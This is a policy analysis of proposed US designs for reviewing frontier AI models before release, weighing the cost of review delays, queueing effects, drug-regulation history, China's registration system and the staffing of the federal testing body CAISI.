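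Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER bill both use the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk", but they differ on who must go to court. Under the July bill, Alder-3 comes down on 5 October and Alder has to go to court to get it back. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to go to court, and Alder-3 stays available until a judge rules against it.

Which is better depends on which mistake one worries about more. If the officials are right about the danger, attackers can use Alder-3 while the case is in court. American judges can reduce this problem by issuing temporary orders within days or even hours, but the officials would need persuasive evidence ready. If the officials are wrong, Alder keeps its customers and its sales. Anthropic lost its best models within hours in June, so it has an obvious reason to want a judge involved from the start.

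Like California's vetoed SB 1047, the draft gives a judge the power to issue a stop order. The objection that political appointees would decide which models are released is therefore weak against both proposals.

### Designs from other industries

Google has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organization funded by its members, and most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to it. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of its rules, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the commission and then to the courts.

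For Alder, the rules of such a body would matter more than its legal form. If the rules only required members to test their models and report the results, Alder could release Alder-3 once it had done both. If they barred members from releasing a model that failed a hacking test, the body could in effect block a release. The threat of expulsion would matter to Alder only if the law required companies to be members to do business, as it largely does for brokers. A FINRA-style body could therefore be anything from a voluntary association to an approval authority.

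White House officials have considered a much weaker, voluntary scheme modelled on film ratings. An American studio can submit a film to the industry's ratings board or release it without a rating. The board can't ban a film, but many cinemas refuse to show unrated ones. An AI review board might rate Alder-3 suitable for vetted security professionals but not for the public. Alder could ignore the rating or never ask for one.

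A rating would affect Alder only if customers took it into account. A hospital might refuse to buy an unrated model, but a criminal would not mind, and might even seek out a model with a bad rating for hacking. The main danger from Alder-3 is to people who never chose to use it, so a rating would protect them less than a film rating protects people choosing what to watch.

Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas have proposed a system that borrows from research ethics boards and from the review of new medicines, two processes that work quite differently from each other. Before American researchers begin most federally funded experiments on people, an ethics board, often a committee at their own university, has to approve their plan. The board must include at least one member from outside the sciences and at least one with no other connection to the institution. It can demand changes, refuse approval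 or suspend an experiment that is going badly, and the university can't overrule a refusal.

In the United States, a company that wants to start testing a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration. It may usually begin after 30 days if the agency has not objected, but it needs the agency's explicit approval to sell the drug later.

If the two designs were combined, a committee with outside members might examine Alder's plan for Alder-3 before anyone outside the company used the model. Alder would then offer it to 20 selected companies, unless officials objected within 30 days. It could release the model to everyone only after officials approved the results of that trial. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June followed roughly this process, but no law set the stages or deadlines.

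Staged review makes sense because scrutiny grows with the number of people who have access. But restricting access is a less reliable way to limit harm from a model than from a drug. A drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and volunteers in a trial have agreed to the risk, whereas one careless or malicious user among Alder's 20 companies could cause an attack on a hospital whose patients never agreed to it. Drug reviewers also judge a medicine for particular diseases. Customers could use Alder-3 for almost anything, so a trial would be a weaker guide to what happens after a wide release.

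### Few of the designs are licences

MONITOR is the only current bill here that makes release depend on official approval. The proposal based on ethics boards and drug review would do the same if it kept their power to refuse. SAFE comes close because it requires testing before deployment. Under the other bills and drafts, Alder can release its model unless someone acts to stop it.

An argument against approval may therefore not apply to most of the designs. Someone who fears that an understaffed office will hold up harmless models has a strong objection to MONITOR and a weaker one to SAFE. The July FRONTIER bill would not delay Alder-3 unless the Secretary issued an order. Its opponents need a different argument, such as that the Secretary might abuse the emergency power, an objection that also applies to SAFE.

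Supporters of review face the same difficulty. If they argue that an expert should examine every advanced model before its public release, their argument supports MONITOR or SAFE, but not the July FRONTIER bill, which requires no such examination. Whether reviewers can recognize a dangerous model matters for every design, including voluntary ones.

| Design | Who examines Alder-3, and when | Who can stop it | If nobody acts | Closest arrangement |
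|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Verification organizations, before release | The government, by withholding approval | It stays unreleased, unless the law treats silence as consent | Approval regime |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside Alder, before internal or outside use | The Commerce Secretary | Alder can release it after the tests | Stop order, with compulsory testing |
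| FRONTIER Act, July | A licensed verification organization, at least every six months; the text requires no test before release | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 days and then 90 days at a time | Alder can release it | Stop order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Verification organizations | The government | Alder can release it | Stop order |
| Senate draft, September | Alder, which must prove on demand that it took reasonable steps | The government | Alder can release it | Stop order |
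| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, at the government's request | Alder can release it | Stop order |
| FINRA-style body | An industry-funded body under government supervision | The body, if its rules allow | Depends on the body's rules | Anything from compulsory testing to approval |
| Film-style ratings | A ratings board, if Alder asks | Nobody | Alder can release it unrated | Voluntary review |
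| Ethics-board and drug-review model | A review board, in stages | The board or officials, if they keep the powers of the originals | A small trial can begin, but general release has to wait | Approval regime |

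## The speed argument: what delay costs and when it is worth paying

A review board could hold a model back for weeks, and some opponents think the harm from that delay would outweigh the benefits of review. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, made this argument in Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published in May 2026 after Kevin Hassett had compared AI review to drug approval. The paper called the worries about hacking legitimate but argued that government review would be too slow. Developers often produce a new model within months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Companies that had to ask permission would face delay, uncertainty and extra costs, and would experiment less. Developers abroad would keep releasing open-weight models that anyone could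 download. Castro concluded that prior approval would weaken American AI without doing much to keep dangerous abilities from determined attackers.

He would rather Congress give CAISI more money for voluntary testing and the country fix the insecure software that attackers already exploit. He also considers AI models more like speech or publishing than like drugs, and Americans have long rejected government approval of what people publish. That objection would apply even to a review that took one day, so it is separate from the argument about speed.

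Delay counts against a board only if the board takes longer than voluntary review would. The extra weeks must also do more harm, either directly or by helping foreign rivals, than they prevent.

The five-to-nine-year figure for aircraft is poor evidence of how long a finished model would wait for release, because manufacturers are still designing, building and flying test aircraft during much of that time.

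Castro's own alternative takes time too. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) also opposes compulsory review and favours Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's suggestion that developers give CAISI access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. The June order allows up to 30 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a limited preview. If voluntary review takes four weeks and a board takes six, the board adds only two weeks of delay.

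### When a delay is worth it

A board does better than voluntary review when:

chance of serious harm × size of the harm × extra share of harm prevented > weekly cost of delay × extra weeks + extra running cost

The left side is the harm that the board prevents on average, and the right side is what the board costs. The extra share is the share of expected harm that a board would prevent minus the share that voluntary testing would prevent. If voluntary testing would prevent 30 percent and a board 50 percent, the extra share is 0.2.

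In an example with invented figures, a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Compared with voluntary review, board review prevents an additional fifth of that harm, worth $200 million, but costs $20 million more per model to run. That leaves a benefit of $180 million before counting delay. If each extra week of delay costs everyone affected a total of $50 million, board review is worth it only if it adds less than 3.6 weeks.

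The answer changes enormously with the chance of harm:

| Chance of serious harm | Value of the harm prevented | Longest delay worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $20 million | None |
| 1 percent | $200 million | 3.6 weeks |
| 10 percent | $2 billion | 39.6 weeks |

At 0.1 percent, the benefit barely covers the cost of the board, even if the board causes no delay. At 10 percent, the benefit justifies a nine-month delay. Well-informed people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the danger of a new model, and that alone could lead them to opposite conclusions about a board. A tenfold disagreement about the size of the harm, or about how much of it the board would prevent, would have the same effect because the rule multiplies the three numbers.

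This is also a reason to hold some models longer than others. Suppose a quick test could pick out the one model in ten that carries nearly all the risk. If the average chance of harm is 1 percent, that model's chance is about 10 percent, and it would be worth holding for months. The other nine could come out at once. A board that held all ten for six weeks would delay nine of them with almost no reduction in risk, and might release the riskiest one too soon.

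The rule treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. People who think this way would accept a longer delay than the table allows.

### What a week costs

The developer's lost sales, the easiest cost to see, can be a misleading measure of what the country loses. If Alder's customers spend $50 million on Birch's model while they wait for Alder-3, Birch gains most of what Alder loses. The customers lose only the difference in quality between the two models. Alder will still object strongly, and the loss could discourage it from investing in Alder-4, particularly if, as Ball argues, developers have only a few months to recover much of a model's cost. But Alder loses less of its advantage if Birch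 must go through the same review.

The harm from review also depends on whether it delays models or stops developers from building them. If every model comes out four weeks late, customers are always four weeks behind, but the gap doesn't grow. They wait an extra four weeks for each model's improvement over the previous one. If uncertainty about review makes a developer abandon a model, customers lose the whole benefit.

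A week's delay does far more harm in some cases than in others. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later analysis of drug regulation, found that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Releasing a model that can find flaws in hospital software might be similarly urgent if attackers were already exploiting those flaws. A board with one fixed waiting period would handle such a case badly unless it could let defenders use the model first.

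### Why queues grow so quickly

A board that takes two weeks to examine a model may still keep a developer waiting for months. Some months bring more models than usual, and the board can't use the quiet months to review models that don't exist yet. The simplest formula for the average time from submission to decision is:

average time in months = 1 ÷ (reviews the board can finish per month − models submitted per month)

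Suppose the board can finish two reviews a month. If developers submit 1.5 models a month on average, a decision takes 1 ÷ (2 − 1.5), or two months. A 20% increase in submissions, to 1.8 a month, more than doubles the wait to 1 ÷ (2 − 1.8), or five months.

This formula assumes that models arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly half a month, the averages would fall to 1.25 months and 2.75 months, still longer than 3.6 weeks. If developers rushed to match each other's releases, arrivals would bunch together and the queue would lengthen.

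Updates could easily overwhelm the board. Developers regularly adjust released models by adding a tool, retraining a filter or improving the answers to certain questions. Suppose the board normally gets 1.5 new models a month and also has to approve updates. If five developers each submit one update every ten months, which is far less often than most developers change their models, they add half a submission a month. The total is then two a month, which is all the board can handle, and the formula no longer gives a finite wait.

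Spare capacity greatly shortens delays. With 1.8 submissions a month, raising the board's capacity from two reviews a month to 2.5 cuts the average delay from five months to about six weeks. If each week of delay costs $50 million, that saves an average of more than $750 million per model. Reviewers would be idle more than a quarter of the time, which might look wasteful to whoever approves the budget, but the board needs that spare capacity to respond quickly.

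### Drug approval before and after deadlines

Drug regulation provides decades of evidence on the effects of adding and removing time limits on review. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. That year, Congress removed the time limit and also required companies to prove that a new drug worked. After that, a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA decided it was safe and effective.

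In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) compared how many new chemical entities companies introduced before and after the law changed. These are drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market and spending on doctors to predict how many they would have introduced in the later period under the old law. He got about 41 a year, so he blamed the new law for the whole decline. He estimated that it hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases would have.

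Peltzman's prediction relies on only fifteen years of data, but a comparison with Britain supports it. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain. From 1966 to 1971 it introduced about half as many. His paper did not cover the law's effects on drug safety, so it doesn't show whether the law was worthwhile overall. He did note that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, which set a deadline for reviews. The severe birth defects that the drug caused in Europe persuaded Congress to remove that deadline.

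The decline in new drugs is a warning for AI, mainly about the evidence a board demands rather than the time review takes. The 1962 law required new evidence that companies could get only through expensive trials, so some drugs no longer seemed worth developing. A frontier model costs so much to train that a developer would be unlikely to abandon it over a few weeks of testing. But if a board required proof that today's tests can't provide, it could stop models that would have been harmless.

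By 1991 the FDA was taking an average of 24.2 months to approve a drug, partly because it was short of staff. Marginal Revolution (2006), an economics blog, described millions of dollars of investment stuck waiting "for want of a much cheaper FDA reviewer". In 1992 Congress passed the first of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, under which companies would pay a fee with each application and the FDA would agree to act within set periods.

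Drug approval times fell to 14.2 months by 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributed about two-thirds of that fall, or six to seven months, to the acts. Most of the effect came in the first five years.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) examined whether faster drug review was worth the risk. They compared the sales of drugs that reached the market sooner with the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew. They estimated that producers gained $7 billion to $11 billion, consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion, and quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Faster review lost at most about 56,000 years of life. That upper limit assumes that faster review was to blame for every withdrawn drug and that none of those drugs had helped anyone.

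That upper limit depends heavily on one drug. Vioxx, a painkiller introduced in 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, but most side effects go unreported. Patient records from California suggest at least 38,000 deaths across the country. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death took away 16 years of life, which would bring the total to more than 600,000 years, about twice their highest estimate of the benefit. One bad approval can therefore outweigh years of faster ones, although the FDA might have approved Vioxx without the acts, so this does not show that deadlines did more harm than good.

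Both results fit the rule above. Faster decisions are very valuable when the reviewer catches about as much danger as before, but a small drop in the share of harm prevented can outweigh the benefit of the time saved. The user-fee acts are good evidence that money and deadlines can shorten a review, but weaker evidence that a regulator can do this without missing more danger.

Even the improved drug timetable would be far too slow for AI. It takes 14.2 months, or about 62 weeks, while the example above justified a wait of at most 39.6 weeks for a model with a 10 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Hassett's comparison with the FDA is therefore useful for deciding who has to prove safety, but not for deciding how long review should take.

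### China's registration system

China has reviewed AI services before release since 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Article 17 of the country's Interim Measures on generative AI requires providers to register any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and to pass a security assessment before deploying it. In practice, the rule covers chatbots and image generators that the public can use.

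Officials had begun with a much lighter rule. From 2022, a company had to register a recommendation algorithm within ten working days after the service started, so registration could not delay the launch. The rules for generative AI refer to the same procedure, but regulators added a second, stricter one.

Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes how China's AI review process worked in 2024, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers who guided companies through it. A company submits its own test results and sets up accounts so that provincial officials can try the model. If the officials dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Nobody formally fails, but a company can stay in the process for a long time. Scholars disagreed about whether to call the process registration or licensing, but the lawyers' accounts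 make it look much more like licensing, at least for products open to the public.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes a list of the services that have completed the process. The list had 64 services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). It had 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October, according to the regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A government can evidently process more than 60 services a month, while an American board for frontier models would probably receive only a few.

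But the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that Chinese officials cared most about content, and the rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". Checking answers to a list of sensitive questions is much easier than finding out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, so the large totals are weak evidence that a board could test for dangerous abilities at the same pace.

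The waiting times are more useful. In February 2026, Beijing officials said the average wait had fallen from four months to two after they began giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That suggests companies had spent much of the wait finding out what officials wanted. A national standard published in 2025 also lets companies check their models against it before they apply, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). Two months is still more than twice the delay that the 1 percent example could justify.

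According to the same comparison, DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model surprised foreign observers in January 2025, first appeared on the register seven months earlier. That entry may have covered an earlier version, so the gap does not show that the model waited seven months. By April 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading developer, had three registrations each, while Alibaba and its affiliates had 66, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. A company with many apps needs many registrations even if its models are no more advanced than its rivals'.

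China's regulator also struggled to keep up with filings, one lawyer told Bit Wise, and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. It now has a lighter route for apps that simply use a model already on the list. Local offices register those apps, and had registered 955 by the end of October. Most updates also seem to avoid a new filing, since the regulator reported only one change to an existing entry in September and October.

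New devices can still require more paperwork. Apple's AI service got a listing for iPhones in July 2026 and a separate one for tablets and laptops in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026). Rules about what counts as a new product affect how many filings the regulator must handle.

Loesel uses China's system as a warning to the United States, because a light registration rule there turned into a power to refuse. That is a fair reading of what happened, but the warning matters less for the American proposals that openly include a power to block models.

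### Would China gain from an American delay?

Castro's claim that American companies would face more restrictions than foreign ones is weaker for China than for most countries. Chinese companies already have to go through review before offering a chatbot at home, and Beijing's two months are longer than the 30 days in the June order. But business products face lower hurdles, and Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad first while they waited for approval at home. A Chinese developer could therefore compete with a delayed American model in other countries even if its own model was not yet available to the public in China.

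How much an American delay would matter depends on the size of the lead. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

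A four-week wait before release would probably slow an American developer by less than four weeks. A full four-week slowdown would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead, but Alder can keep developing and training Alder-4 while officials examine Alder-3. If every Alder model came out four weeks late, Alder's lead in released products would shrink by four weeks in total, not four weeks per model. Lost revenue could slow Alder's later research, but one month's sales are a small part of what a large developer spends.

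Even a delay to training may have little effect if other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though the group thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. A delay before release, unlike the one Lifland modeled, leaves training alone, so it could slow research even less.

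Lifland wants a much longer slowdown and was arguing that Anthropic had done too little, so a low number helps his argument. Amodei had just as much reason to describe the sacrifice as large. They were also measuring different things. Six weeks can matter a great deal to companies that are a few months apart and competing for customers, yet barely change when the technology becomes dangerous.

Delaying a developer's own use of a new model would have a larger effect on research. Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help build later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing so as AI took over more of the work, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a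 half to five months.

A law such as the SAFE AI Act, which requires testing before internal use, could therefore shrink the American lead more than one that covers only release. Lifland sees that delay as a benefit because it gives people more time to make AI safe. Someone who mainly fears that China will get ahead would see it as a harm unless China slowed down too. Lifland accepts that problem and thinks a slowdown as long as he wants would probably need an international agreement.

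Chinese developers also have restricted access to the best chips for training, running and safety-testing their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, though they have been adapting to the shortage. An American review that delayed Alder-3 by a few weeks would not give them more chips. Releasing an American model might even help them, because competitors can then study its answers and train on them.

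Castro's point about open-weight models is harder to answer. Suppose attackers would use Alder-3 evenly over two years, but a Chinese developer will publish an equally capable open-weight model six months after Alder's release. Fixing Alder-3 then prevents harm in only the first quarter of those two years. The extra share of harm prevented falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the benefit from $200 million to $50 million, and the longest worthwhile delay from 3.6 weeks to about four days.

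This calculation leaves out what people could do with the six months. The benefit would be larger if trusted defenders used Alder-3 to repair their software, because the Chinese model would then find fewer flaws when it arrived. Defenders couldn't do this if the model were held back from everyone.

Competition with China is therefore a strong objection to a long or unpredictable review. The five-month queue in the earlier example could use up most of a six-month lead in released products. Competition is a much weaker objection to a review that lasts a few weeks and lets research continue.

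### Ways to shorten the wait

A fixed deadline for review gives developers a date they can plan around. On the 1 percent figures, a limit of three extra weeks would be worthwhile and a limit of four would not, though nobody knows the real numbers that precisely. The July FRONTIER bill limits how long an emergency order can last, but a board that examined every model would also need a time limit for each examination. That period would have to start when an application was complete, so a slow board could postpone the start by repeatedly asking for more documents. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring the board to list anything missing within a few days.

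A deadline can also make reviewers careless. If they have only two days left and an unexplained test result, they may approve the model because refusal requires a stronger case. Letting the board extend the review once, briefly and with written reasons, would probably be safer than automatic approval, though the board would still need enough staff to do the reviews properly.

Testing during training could save the most time. OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 after its main training, which would have given government testers plenty of time to work alongside its engineers. If a full review takes six weeks and testers can do five weeks of it before Alder-3 is ready, the review adds only one week. Its cost then falls to $70 million, below the $200 million benefit. Testers would still have to check the final version after any late changes. They would also need access to unfinished models,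 which developers may be reluctant to give for fear of leaks.

Staged release keeps some of a model's benefits while testing continues. If vetted customers account for 60 percent of the model's value, giving them early access reduces the cost of delay from $50 million to $20 million a week. The longest worthwhile delay rises from 3.6 to 9 weeks if the early customers cause no extra harm. But someone has to choose those customers, and customers left out may fall behind competitors with access.

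Exempting minor updates would do the most to prevent a queue. In the earlier example, removing 0.3 updates a month would cut the average time from five months to two. Deciding what counts as minor is difficult, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, while a large change to its writing style may be harmless. Developers could run a short set of tests after each update and resubmit the model only if its hacking ability had risen, or its safeguards had weakened, by more than a set amount. The board should compare each version with the last one it reviewed, so that a developer can't avoid review by splitting a major upgrade into ten minor ones.

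## The bureaucracy argument: cost, staff and rules that age

Bureaucracy and delay are separate complaints about review. Alder might have to file 10,000 pages about Alder-3 but get an answer in a week, or file one page and wait six months. The decision rule for delay counts the paperwork as part of the board's running cost.

People who call a review board bureaucratic may mean that compliance would cripple small companies, that the government can't hire people who understand the models, that the board's rules would soon be outdated, or that it would grow more powerful and more timid. Voluntary review could have the same faults. The current arrangement already involves several federal agencies and a few state laws, and will soon involve outside auditors.

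### What compliance costs a small developer

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, test reports and audits whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose these cost $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 10 percent for a company with revenue of $50 million, and could easily equal the smaller company's whole profit.

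Whether the smaller company would have to pay depends on how the law defines the developers it covers. The July FRONTIER bill counts a developer as "large" only if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A company could meet the revenue test while earning only $17 million a year, and compliance costs of $5 million a year would take about 30 percent of that. Over the three years, those costs would total $15 million, at most 1.5 percent of its AI spending. A company like this relies on its investors' money, so its revenue is a poor measure of what it can afford.

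The heaviest duties apply to roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Even the lightest apply only above the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training costs about $140 million, and a developer that can pay for it can also afford to write up its tests.

An earlier draft of the Great American AI Act, from June, would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call put the draft's threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue the previous year. *Congress moves at tech pace* had objected that a lab with plenty of capital and no sales would have no obligations, and it welcomed the July changes. Those changes fixed only part of the problem, because the higher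 tiers apply only to developers that meet both revenue and spending thresholds. A lab that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would have to publish reports on its models but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

The complaint is stronger for people who modify other developers' models. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, counts the computing power used in a model's original training as well as in later fine-tuning. If a university spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model, the result may also count as a frontier model, and it is unclear whether the university would then have a frontier developer's duties. Congress could easily fix this by exempting small modifications.

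Open-weight developers would do the paperwork for release but escape much of the later oversight. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as one example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that first offers a model online and later publishes its weights may have to write two reports. Once the weights are public, the developer can't see what people do with their copies. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that incident reporting therefore hardly works for open models.

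The institute also worried about young companies when it analyzed a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. It compared audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. After the July bill's first year, a company that becomes "large" has 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Fee waivers like those in drug regulation could ease the burden. The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

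A small developer can avoid the cost of voluntary federal review by declining it, but it can't opt out of state law. Large developers face a good deal of duplication. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, and both also require large developers to keep information about their ownership on file. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the state laws, the EU's code and CAISI's arrangements don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A federal law might reduce the total paperwork if it replaced the state laws, as the July bill would, but it would add to the paperwork if it left them in place.

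### Whether the government can hire the testers

CAISI has very little money for a body that tests the most advanced models. IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, or $26 million for a minimal version.

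Congress has considered larger sums. A House committee unanimously approved a separate bill by Representative Obernolte that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reported that the draft Great American AI Act would have provided $300 million for three years of evaluations.

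| Funding for CAISI | Amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | FedScoop |
| Obernolte's separate CAISI bill | $20 million | FedScoop |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | IFP |
| Estimated cost of all its assigned work | $84 million | IFP |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | Gizmodo |

IFP's cost model gives a rough idea of how many people these sums would pay for. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and a full cost of $350,000 per person, with computing, contracts and other overheads on top. On those assumptions, $10 million supports about 22 people and $84 million about 185. If a law put ten government evaluators inside each of five developers, they would cost about $23 million a year in total. That is more than twice CAISI's appropriation, but small compared with the harm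 that a single bad release might cause.

Pay is an obstacle to hiring testers. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* put the highest federal salaries at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay even for median talent. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested that experts might come to CAISI for temporary "tours of duty". CAISI has also looked for guest researchers and non-profit partners, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. OpenAI's proposal included faster hiring, but the Institute for Security and Technology noted that this doesn't close the pay gap.

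Britain has recruited much better with similar salaries. The UK AI Security Institute has a technical staff of more than 100, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is close to the top of the ordinary American pay scale, but it has money for many more posts than CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million.

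IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. That looks too high, because the American government spends only about four times as much as the British one, and the British figure implied by ABC News would scale up to a little over $300 million. Either sum is far more than anyone in Congress has proposed.

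The British institute shows that a government can recruit capable testers without matching what technology companies pay. The example has limits, because those companies pay less in London than in San Francisco. The institute also does research and testing without any power to refuse a release, and some scientists who enjoy that work might not want to join a licensing office.

Some of CAISI's difficulties have little to do with pay. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. More money alone would not persuade a good researcher to join an office that changes its leader so often.

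Voluntary review needs the same experts as mandatory review. The June order also brings in more agencies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA. Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025. CISA later began to rebuild, but in September about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). IFP noted that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release in April.

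When several agencies are involved, someone also has to coordinate them. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, and that three of its senior staff would now report to them. A White House official mentioned coordination problems. A letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) shows that Senator Ted Budd sent his June questions about CAISI to those two officials, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

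Private auditors have the advantage of being able to pay market salaries. But their industry barely exists yet, as the Institute for Security and Technology warned. If the six companies in the Joint Commitment each hired a different auditor with ten specialists, they would need 60 specialists in total. One government team could examine the companies in turn with fewer people, as long as the companies didn't all release models in the same month.

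### How long it takes to change a rule

American agencies make most binding rules through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, considers them, and publishes a final version with an explanation. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency ignored an important objection or gave poor reasons, so agencies write long explanations. For significant rules, a White House office usually reviews both the proposal and the final version.

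| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The agency drafts a proposal | No fixed limit |
| The White House reviews it | Normally up to 90 days |
| The public comments | Often 30 to 60 days |
| The agency answers the comments and revises the rule | No fixed limit |
| The White House reviews the final version | Normally up to 90 days |
| The rule takes effect | Usually at least 30 days after publication |

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average to complete, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. A later study by the same office found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average.

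The legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that rulemaking had "ossified" because courts, presidents and Congress had added so many requirements that agencies had become reluctant to start new rules or revise old ones. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in 2012 on four decades of rules from the Interior Department and found only weak, mixed evidence for it. Both may be right, because agencies issue many routine rules that nobody contests. Companies would hire expensive lawyers to contest a rule that decides when they may release a frontier model, so that rule would probably be slow to make or revise.

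The July FRONTIER bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules. They would cover developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organizations, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to count. If the White House took its full 90 days for each of two reviews and the public had 60 days to comment, those steps would take 240 days. Officials could still meet the deadline if each review took 20 days and the comment period lasted 30, which would leave 110 days for drafting and answering comments. But the 180 days would start before the Under Secretary had any staff.

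If the rules were late, large developers would still have to publish their safety frameworks a year after enactment, even if officials had not yet settled what a framework must contain. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organization, but no organization could get a licence until the licensing rules existed.

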